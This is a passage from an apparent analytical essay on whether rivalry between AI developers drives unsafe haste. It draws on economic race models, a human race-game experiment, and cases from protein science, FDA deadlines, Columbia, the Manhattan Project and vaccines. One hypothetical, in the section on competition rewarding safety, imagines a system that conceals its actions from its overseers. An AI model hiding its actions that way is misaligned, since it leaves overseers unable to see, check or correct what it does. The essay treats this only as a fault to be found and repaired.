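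Competition can make firms hurry or wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that rivals can deploy a system too early if there is an advantage to being first, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's mistakes, which can make them slower to deploy than if a single owner controlled them all.

### An experiment with people

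Models rely on assumptions about how players respond to incentives, so it helps to check them against what people do. The closest thing to a test is a game based on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). In that model, each player develops AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster, say by a factor of 1.5, but carries a probability p of a setback in which the player loses everything. Players tend to copy strategies that earn more.

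When a large prize is close, the players do better overall with unsafe development as long as p is below about 0.33. They finish one and a half times as fast and keep 1 − p of the winnings, so their average return is 1.5 × (1 − p), compared with 1 if they all play safe. But safe play spreads only when p is above about 0.78. An unsafe player wins the whole prize against a safe opponent and splits it with an unsafe one. A safe player splits the prize with a safe opponent and gets nothing against an unsafe one. Against an even mix of opponents, unsafe play therefore wins three times as much of the prize, before counting its speed. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, the players end up developing unsafely even though they would all be better off if they all played safe.

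Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who also worked on the earlier model, turned this into an online experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and the players split the prize if they tied.

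A player who won the game could still lose everything they had earned in it if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk was the share of rounds in which they had done so, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30 percent chance of losing their earnings. Losers did not face this risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

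Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment, and both failed. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. The 10 percent group, which was added later, played somewhat differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. The group played less unsafely according to one caption, but more unsafely according to the regressions and the discussion.

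The findings behind the paper's title came from looking for patterns afterwards in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that players tended to follow their opponents. After playing Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. In the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

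The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. In the simpler analyses, which don't separate these situations, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe play.

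A bigger problem for our question is that every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the private risk but not the competition, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the unsafe play competition caused. The payoffs suggest that it caused a good deal, though only if participants were weighing them. In the 60 percent group, a player who was certain of the prize could expect 109 units from nine safe rounds. Nine unsafe rounds would be worth about 122 units, but the 60 percent chance of losing them all lowers the average to 49. Such a player should always choose Safe, yet participants often chose Unsafe. However, they treated a 60 percent risk and a 90 percent risk alike, so they may not have been doing this arithmetic, and some might have gambled even without an opponent.

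Players in the game also could not skip precautions without moving faster, because unsafe moves were both faster and riskier. A better experiment would include some players without rivals and let everyone choose speed and safety separately. It would also need to put some of the risk on other people, since a reckless winner in this game harms nobody else.

Experiments with AI players have not filled these gaps. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game and added versions with three, four and five players. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how developers would behave.

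### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make developers more careful. A hospital doesn't want an AI system that invents test results, and if the one it buys does, it can switch to a competitor's, which a monopolist's customers can't do. Insurers can charge a careless developer more, and courts can make it pay for the damage. If safety wins business, a developer with rivals might spend more on it than a monopolist would.

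This requires customers who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, and who matter more to the developer than the prize for coming first. Han and colleagues model both conditions. In each round, unsafe players may be caught, and if they are, they earn nothing for that round. When the final prize is far away and most of the money comes from the rounds, unsafe play becomes rare if detection is likely enough. But losing a round's income matters little when the prize is close and enormous. Customers can therefore discipline a company that depends on yearly contracts more easily than one that expects to own the whole market in two years.

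The harm also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. A faulty medical summary harms a known patient of a paying customer, but if a model helps a stranger design a virus, the victims may never have heard of the developer, and its customers may still be satisfied with the product. The report also notes that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious competitor.

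*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of a potential catastrophe does not deter developers from racing. A developer that waits still suffers if its rival deploys a disastrous system, so the loss cancels out when the developer compares racing with waiting. By the same reasoning, a penalty that falls only on the developer responsible would not cancel out, so liability could deter racing even though fear of a shared disaster does not.

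But a court can't take more than a company has. If a developer worth $100 billion risks causing $2 trillion of damage, it can lose at most a twentieth of that amount, and it would pay nothing after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts. Compulsory insurance could help, because the developer would have to pay for the risk in advance. The insurer would need to be able to cover the loss and estimate its likelihood. The premium would also have to be large enough to matter to companies whose leaders, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, describe the pursuit of AGI in existential terms.

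Competition is therefore more likely to improve safety against ordinary failures than against catastrophes, although the two overlap. Suppose again that Rowan's testers find in the tenth month that its system conceals some of its actions from its overseers. No bank wants software that hides what it does with the accounts, so if customers could discover the fault, Rowan would have a commercial reason to take the four months to repair it. If only Rowan's testers can detect it, customers will see a finished product in month twelve and a competitor's in month fourteen, and will have no reason to prefer the laboratory that waits.

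## How fast would developers go without rivals?

Rowan, the hypothetical laboratory with a competitor close behind it, would spend eighteen months on its next system instead of twelve if the competitor went bankrupt. We assumed the eighteen-month figure, however. Ending the race would gain little if real developers would take only a few weeks longer without rivals, but if they would take years longer, rivalry causes most of the present haste. Every frontier developer has rivals, so nobody can observe how long one would take without them, and the estimates come from economic models.

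### Why competition brings inventions forward

The economist Barzel (1968) argued in *Optimal timing of innovations* that competition to be first brings innovations too early. The legal scholar Kitch explains in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* that Barzel thought unused technical knowledge was much like fisheries and pools of oil. Nobody owns a fish until they catch it, so competing boats deplete a fishery faster than a single owner would.

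Suppose a product will cost $100 billion to develop, no matter when it is developed. The annual profit it could earn grows by 5 percent a year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A company with the sole right to develop it would wait until the first year's profit reached $10 billion, because until then waiting saves more in interest than it gives up in profit. At that point the product is worth $200 billion, twice its development cost.

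If anyone may develop it, some company will move a little sooner to secure the $100 billion gain, and another will move sooner still. This continues until the race has used up the whole gain, which happens when the first year's profit is $5 billion, about fourteen years earlier.

Barzel's remedy was to grant or auction the exclusive right to develop a technology. Larch, with no competitor for five years, is roughly in the position of a company that holds such a right. In Barzel's argument, hurrying only wastes money. Hurrying with AI may also cause a catastrophe, so a developer with no rivals has another reason to wait if it believes in the danger.

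### How far would a lone firm go?

Fudenberg and Koh add the danger in *Racing to Ruin*, which models how far two firms push a risky technology. The model assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and that the risk disappears once both have stopped.

Competing firms always get at least as far as a firm whose rival stayed at the starting point. If each sees at once when the other stops, they go no further than the level at which a firm would not want to continue even if its rival stopped and let it pull ahead. A firm can stop there without fear of falling behind, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

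The gap between the two limits depends on how the firms make money. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both firms sell the same product and better technology lowers their costs. The lower limit is 0.511 on the model's scale of technology and the upper limit is 0.588, so a race seems to matter little. In another example, the firms divide a growing market and the more advanced one gets the larger share. With typical values from the paper, the upper limit is nearly twice the lower one.

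Fudenberg and Koh call the firm at the lower limit a monopolist, but it can still take customers from the rival at the starting point. The first row below applies their formulas to a firm that has the market to itself.

| Chance of disaster before the firms stop | Selling the same product | Dividing a market |
|---|---|---|
| No rival at all | 0% | 22% |
| Rival stuck at the starting point | 23% | 44% |
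| Two level rivals, at most | 25% | 78% |

In the first market, a firm with no rival would never start developing AI. It already earns wide margins, so the extra profit from lower costs would not outweigh the risk. Nearly all of the danger in that market comes from having a rival to take customers from, even one that is not advancing. In the second market, a lone firm would still accept a 22 percent chance of disaster because its profits grow so quickly.

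The upper limit disappears if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops then falls behind while the other carries on, and both may prefer to race until disaster strikes. In one example with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, this can happen if firms take more than fifteen years on average to notice. Firms could easily notice sooner than that, but the threshold is this high only because the technology in the example is so dangerous that half of all races would end in disaster within about eight months. If the hazard were 40 percent lower, firms would have to notice within seven years to rule this out.

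Even with faster detection, each firm would like the other to stop first, so both overshoot the limit, though by less as detection improves.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, and that a firm takes two years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is reasonable below about 9 percent, both race until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, they might both stop at once or both race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes unlikely. At 50 percent, two reasonable firms race to disaster at most 4 percent of the time.

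Better monitoring can backfire when trust is low. It makes stopping first less risky, but it also reduces the downside of continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. At some levels of trust, the second effect is enough to break an agreement to stop together.

### What a month of delay is worth

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms choose how far to go, but not how fast. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose their pace during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. If all three choose 50 percent, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

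To find out whether a laboratory would slow down, Gan calculates how much hazard one more month would remove. At the 18-month pace, a month's delay removes nearly 11 percentage points of cumulative hazard through extra safety knowledge but adds between 2 and 3 through longer exposure to existing systems. The net reduction of 8.3 points would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

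Whether that is worth a month depends on who is deciding.

If a common rule sets one pace for everyone, a month's delay doesn't change the laboratories' relative positions. It reduces the value of their eventual payoff by only 0.25 percent, because they receive it a month later. The laboratories would therefore do best to accept any month of delay that lowers the hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points.

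A laboratory that decides alone also loses 0.25 percent by waiting, but it delays only its own system. Since each laboratory creates a third of the danger, this reduces the total hazard by only a third as much as a delay by all three. Even if being first earned nothing, the laboratory would therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would remove more than 0.75 points. The hazard externality is the difference between that threshold and the 0.25 points that would justify a joint delay.

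In a race, waiting also reduces the chance of winning the commercial prize. If each laboratory is worth 1 without the prize, Gan's prize is worth 3. Three level laboratories each have a one-third chance of winning it, so each has an expected payoff of 1 + 1 = 2. Arriving a month early raises a laboratory's chance from 33.3 to about 35 percent, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. A month's delay then lowers that payoff by 2.75 percent altogether. Because the laboratory again delays only a third of the danger, it waits only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the danger by more than about 8.3 points.

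The laboratories slow down until another month is no longer worth its cost:

| | Hazard a month must remove | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |

A company with no rivals would behave as if it were under the common rule, because it would take the whole hazard into account and have nobody to beat. In Gan's model, it would therefore take almost four times as long as three racing developers. Most of the change comes when the last rival disappears. Four or five laboratories would finish in about 15 months, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. Two would take 28 months, with a 53 percent chance.

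### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent. Gan also tries removing the hazard externality first, by making each laboratory count all the danger it creates while still competing for the prize. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 33 percent, so then removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction.

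The two answers differ because the forces multiply each other. Without the externality, a laboratory would accept a month of delay if it removed at least 2.75 points of hazard, and without the contest it would accept one that removed at least 0.75. With both, it requires 8.25, because it weighs everything it gains from speed against only a third of the danger. There is no single correct way to divide the reduction between the two forces. Averaged over the two orders in which they can be considered, the contest accounts for 65 percent of it, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

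This also limits what one careful laboratory can do. If one laboratory adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, because each now has only one serious competitor. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A milder rule for all three can do more than one laboratory's near-total restraint. If they all limited research to 10 percent, the chance would be 52 percent.

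Open publication would remove both forces in the model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would speed up everyone's systems as well as its own. Each would then consider the whole danger and choose the pace that the common rule would set. Real laboratories publish late and withhold some findings, so some competition would remain. Foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, could also use the published findings.

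In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan therefore finds that it would not slow the race. The accord could still make AI safer, but the laboratories would offset part of the gain by speeding up, as they would with a larger safety share. For example, if safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent. If the laboratories kept to their old pace, it would fall to 63 percent.

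### How much does Gan assume?

Gan assumes, rather than predicts, that competing laboratories will finish in 18 months, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose that pace. The contest accounts for so much of the haste partly because Gan attributes to it whatever haste the other forces can't explain.

Impatient laboratories could move as fast as racing ones, so we could not tell from pace alone whether laboratories were racing. Gan assumes that they discount the future by 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. With three laboratories and no contest, a rate of 2.75 percent a month would produce the same 18-month takeoff, since three times 2.75 is 8.25. Profits a year away would then be worth 28 percent less than profits today. That discount is steep but conceivable for a company with enormous bills and investors in a hurry.

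A single developer would take all of the danger into account, so it would have to be far more impatient to go that fast, valuing profits a year away at 63 percent less than profits today.

This changes if AI is less dangerous. Gan finds that the value of a month falls in proportion to the cumulative hazard, so less impatience is enough to justify the same pace. We can use this to calculate how much less a developer would have to value profits a year away, compared with profits today, to choose the 18-month pace without any contest:

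| Chance of catastrophe at that pace | Three laboratories | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 28% less | 63% less |
| 25% | 7% less | 19% less |
| 10% | 2.5% less | 7% less |

In the bottom row, even a lone developer with a fairly ordinary discount rate would go as fast as three laboratories racing for the prize. Gan says surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the danger. Those estimates aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than the average case. Still, somebody who believes them should expect ending the race to help much less than somebody who believes the AI Futures Project would.

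A developer chooses its speed based on how much danger it believes there is, even if that belief is wrong. If the true chance of catastrophe is 75 percent but a lone developer estimates it at 10 percent, that developer may go as fast as the racing laboratories and be just as dangerous.

In Gan's model, laboratories also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff. Such income might lead a developer to slow down, because computing power taken from research can serve paying customers, or to speed up, because a better AI model can earn more from the same chips. Gan's model omits benefits to the public too, so the common rule sets the best pace for the laboratories but not necessarily for anyone else.

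Finally, Gan assumes a fixed safety share, which rules out the possibility that competition also makes developers cut corners. If it does, ending the race would reduce the danger by more than he calculates.

### Reasons to hurry without a rival

A developer without competitors might still hurry to save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

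His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Building it immediately would lengthen the average life as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

That compares building it now with never building it, so we can't use it to decide how fast to go. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually between a few months and several years. As with Larch, waiting helps least when safety research is either very fast or very slow.

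Bostrom's reasons for haste are compatible with Gan's slow schedule. People with an average of 40 years left to live have about a 0.21 percent chance of dying each month. Bostrom's middle discount rate is 3 percent a year, the same as Gan's 0.25 percent a month. Adding the two rates, a single developer acting for everyone alive would accept a month's delay if it removed more than about 0.46 percentage points of hazard. In Gan's model, such a developer would take between 55 and 69 months, with a 6 to 12 percent chance of catastrophe. It would go as fast as the racing laboratories only if the chance of catastrophe at their pace were below about 7 percent. Saving lives is a good reason not to wait for decades, but it does not justify an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

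Bostrom and Gan disagree more about when to wait. Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. He therefore often recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing before deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A lone developer who took this advice would look much like a racing one until the last stage. Gan assumes that researchers learn the same amount per month at every stage, which makes it better to wait early, while the systems are less dangerous.

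Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, considers Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. The description is only partly fair, since Bostrom also recommends a pause and warns that a badly run one could do more harm than good. But he counts only people who are already alive. Including future generations would favour a slower pace, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a few years' delay would harm them very little. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people.

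A developer without rivals might still gamble on deploying risky AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. By Bostrom's reasoning, old and sick people have the most to gain from moving quickly. A company founder in his seventies could therefore want to move faster than the public should allow, even without competitors.

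The other reason to expect developers to move fast without rivals is that AI is making AI research easier. In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and by October OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. The agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October.

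AI agents are much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models. OpenAI also found that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these figures suggest, because the work agents can't do, and possibly the supply of chips, will limit it.

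A monopolist could use the same agents to go faster, but the extra speed might not be worth the risk. Gan varies how long the takeoff would take at the standard research share of 50 percent, while keeping the chance of catastrophe at that pace at 75 percent. If it would take 36 months, racing laboratories finish in 39 months, and under a common rule the takeoff lasts 84. If better technology cuts the 36 months to 9, racing laboratories finish in 7 months, but the takeoff still lasts 63 under the common rule. Racing laboratories use nearly all of the extra speed, while a single owner that took the danger seriously would use little of it, because its schedule depends mainly on how quickly it can learn to make AI safe.

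In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

But slowing down may be harder than Gan's model implies, even without a rival. In his model, computing power that laboratories stop using for research goes to customers. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, researchers' use of computing power for training and experiments on those models fell by 59 percent. Their use of it on other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. Fear of competitors may partly explain this, but a monopolist's researchers would also have had expensive idle chips and other experiments they wanted to run.

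## What do other fields show about haste with and without rivals?

Frontier AI developers all have rivals, but people in a few other fields have done similar work with and without competitors, or have hurried when nobody could overtake them. The closest parallel comes from biologists who work out the shapes of proteins.

### Promising proteins

Drug designers often need to know a protein's shape to find molecules that will bind to it. Biologists usually work out the shape by growing crystals of the protein, passing X-rays through them and fitting a three-dimensional model to the results. They deposit these models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with standard measures of how well each model fits the data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used those measures to compare the quality of more than 20,000 models.

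In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same two economists found that teams who lost a race to publish a structure received 21 percent fewer citations.

Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein was from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it. Teams were over 60 percent more likely to race each other on proteins near the top of this scale than on those near the bottom. Biologists finished the structures of the promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter. The same scientist typically did worse work on promising proteins than on others, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins can't fully explain the result.

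This alone doesn't tell us whether opportunity or rivalry lowered the quality, because the promising proteins attracted the rivals. But about a fifth of the structures came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published journal articles about only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had much less to lose if somebody beat them. Hill and Stein's estimates give the following differences between a very promising protein and an unpromising one:

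| | Other laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

The structural genomics groups, which cared less about being first, spent longer on the proteins that mattered most. If their behavior shows how scientists work without a race, rivalry accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in quality at the other laboratories. The rest could be because promising proteins are harder to work on, or because the structural genomics groups also raced a little.

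The structural genomics groups also had larger teams than the other laboratories and tended to choose simpler proteins, although adjusting for protein size hardly changes the result. They finished more than a year sooner on average, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper. Their work on promising proteins was still better, so a short project was not necessarily careless.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied whether scientists faced a rival, which the online AI race game did not do. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those told that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they almost certainly had no competitor. The scientists facing a competitor also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of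 six precautions. The drop was between 5 and 10 percent for the most substantial precautions, which were repeating the main experiment and running additional experiments. A larger survey found similar effects in most other fields of science.

These are only intentions, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check. Still, competition seems to have shortened their schedules much more than it reduced the checks they planned. Scientists who carry out every check can still do worse work, because they have less time to grow a good crystal or repeat a disappointing measurement.

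### Deadlines without competitors

Some people hurry even though they have no rivals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) alone decides which new drugs companies may sell in the United States, and until 1992 it had no deadlines for its reviews. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to decide on most applications within twelve months, or six for the most important drugs. In 1997 the twelve-month deadline was cut to ten months.

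Approvals began to pile up just before the deadlines. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) found that the FDA's approval rate for important drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. They found no such pile-up before the deadlines existed.

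Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn had already published a study of these approvals in 2008. It covered 313 drugs, 97 of which the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 percent of those 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or had to carry a "black box" warning, the strongest kind.

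The FDA disputed this. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. One of its deputy directors said it approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, whereas Carpenter had counted fewer than a third. Carpenter then admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his corrected figures, in which 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. The rate near the deadline was now about three times the rate for other drugs, down from more than four times, and the comparison was based on only about two dozen drugs with severe problems.

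The 2011 study covered a longer period and controlled for the disease each drug treated, among other factors. Drugs approved just before a deadline had about 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal.

Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that the researchers looked for signs that the FDA takes longest over doubtful drugs, which would leave more of them waiting when the deadline arrives, and found none. The drugs near the deadline were no more likely to be the first of their kind or to have needed advice from an outside panel. This makes the explanation less likely, but it is still possible because reviewers may have had doubts that these measures don't capture.

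The comparison group included some drugs that the FDA had approved well before the deadline, after shorter reviews. So the danger seems to come less from a short review than from having to finish one before the reviewers are ready. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the last stages suffer most, when the agency decides what the label will say and how doctors should manage the risks.

The FDA risked public criticism and the loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed a deadline. Its position was a little like Rowan's in the tenth month, when the testers find a fault and a competitor is due to release in the fourteenth. Larch could be in the same position without a competitor if it had promised its investors a launch date. Competition may also have affected the FDA indirectly, because the drug companies that wanted faster reviews had rivals.

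The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how a deadline can affect people who already have a warning. A piece of foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch in January 2003 and damaged a wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressure among the organizational causes. NASA had promised to launch a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down the seconds to that date.

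NASA was not racing a rival to finish the space station, and Russia was a partner in it. But the program was over budget, and NASA wanted to show the White House and Congress that it could keep a promise. When a large piece of foam hit another shuttle in October 2002, managers did not require engineers to resolve the problem before the next flight. They let the analysis deadline slip past Columbia's launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers never obtained them.

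We can't tell from one accident how much the schedule mattered. Foam had been hitting shuttles for two decades, and NASA had grown used to it. But taking the problem seriously would have meant delaying flights, and by 2002 the schedule had little room for delay.

### After the race for the bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, began as a race. Many of its physicists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having one. The project continued at full speed. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than between Germany's surrender in May 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima in August.

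The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled why his colleagues had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Oppenheimer similarly told his security hearing in 1954 that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only once it works. He was talking about the hydrogen bomb, but said the same had been true of the atomic bomb.

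By late 1944, neither Germany nor Japan could have built an atomic bomb first, and the Soviet Union was years behind. The Manhattan Project's haste after that was therefore mostly not racing, but curiosity was only part of the reason for it. The United States was still at war, and President Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. The first test took place the day before the conference opened.

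Fear of Germany had also created much of the opportunity. Without that fear, the government might never have paid for the laboratories and factories. Once they existed, finishing the bomb was much cheaper than starting it had been. A frontier AI developer whose rivals disappeared would likewise keep its data centers and staff.

Two men at Los Alamos were fatally careless after the war ended, though neither was racing anyone. In August 1945, a few days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a metal brick onto a plutonium core and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Louis Slotin was demonstrating an experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold two parts of the assembly apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died too.

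### Rivals without a finish line

In other industries, such as car exhaust testing, firms compete but gain nothing by being first. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites and found that garages with more competitors passed more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

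Drivers want their cars to pass emissions tests, and the pollution from a car that should fail mostly harms other people, so strict garages lose business to lenient ones. Bennett and colleagues argue that competition is especially likely to make firms break rules for their customers when the firms have little freedom to compete on price. The garages' leniency is close to pure corner-cutting, since they were not trying to finish anything before their competitors.

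Carmakers face a similar temptation. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, researchers compared emissions on the road with the strength of competition and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. But carmakers can also pollute more by cooperating. Three German manufacturers agreed to limit the size of their tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust, because bigger tanks take up trunk space that buyers want.

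In American nuclear power, by contrast, competition was associated with better safety on several measures, though many people had expected owners to save money on it. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on a competitive market. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors before and after their sale with those that stayed under price regulation. The sold reactors had fewer fires and sudden malfunctions and exposed their workers to less radiation, even as they generated more electricity.

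Hausman thinks the new owners took better care of the reactors because shutdowns had become so expensive. At a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is shut down. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers may worry less about lost sales. There was also no prize for the owner who restarted first.

The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected problems they found in the data and methods, and the fall in emergency shutdowns became much smaller. With 2008 and 2009 excluded, it was no longer statistically significant. The safer conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors noticeably less safe.

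Hausman warns that even this result might not hold under weaker rules. A fault is expensive for the owner partly because regulators can keep an unsafe reactor closed. She also notes that an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less reason to repair it. An AI company that expects a single release to decide the contest could likewise have less reason to fix faults.

### Speed without skipped steps

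Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, shows that spending money can sometimes speed up work without giving up safety. Companies normally wait for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and build up production only when they know a vaccine works. From May 2020, the government paid for them to do much of this at the same time. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw away the doses and lose the money.

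The large trials still took place. Moderna, for instance, tested its vaccine in a trial of about 30,000 people. The FDA also told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, although the White House wanted to move faster. More money could not have shortened those two months. The agency authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

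The companies had many rivals, at home and abroad. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun. The next month, the heads of nine Western drug companies promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They gave up little by promising this, because the FDA would probably have rejected applications without such trials anyway.

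Haste still led to mistakes. Hill and Stein mention a trial in which AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half a dose. They think extreme time pressure probably caused the mistake, and other scientists said it had reduced their confidence in the results. The trials also could not detect the rarest side effects. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in a few people per million, which doctors discovered only after millions had received it.

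AI developers could copy part of this approach by paying for outside testers, secure computers and duplicate research teams before they know which they will need. That would help with safety work that people can do in parallel, but less with the slow cycle of finding a fault, repairing it and testing the repair.

### When one failure could harm everyone

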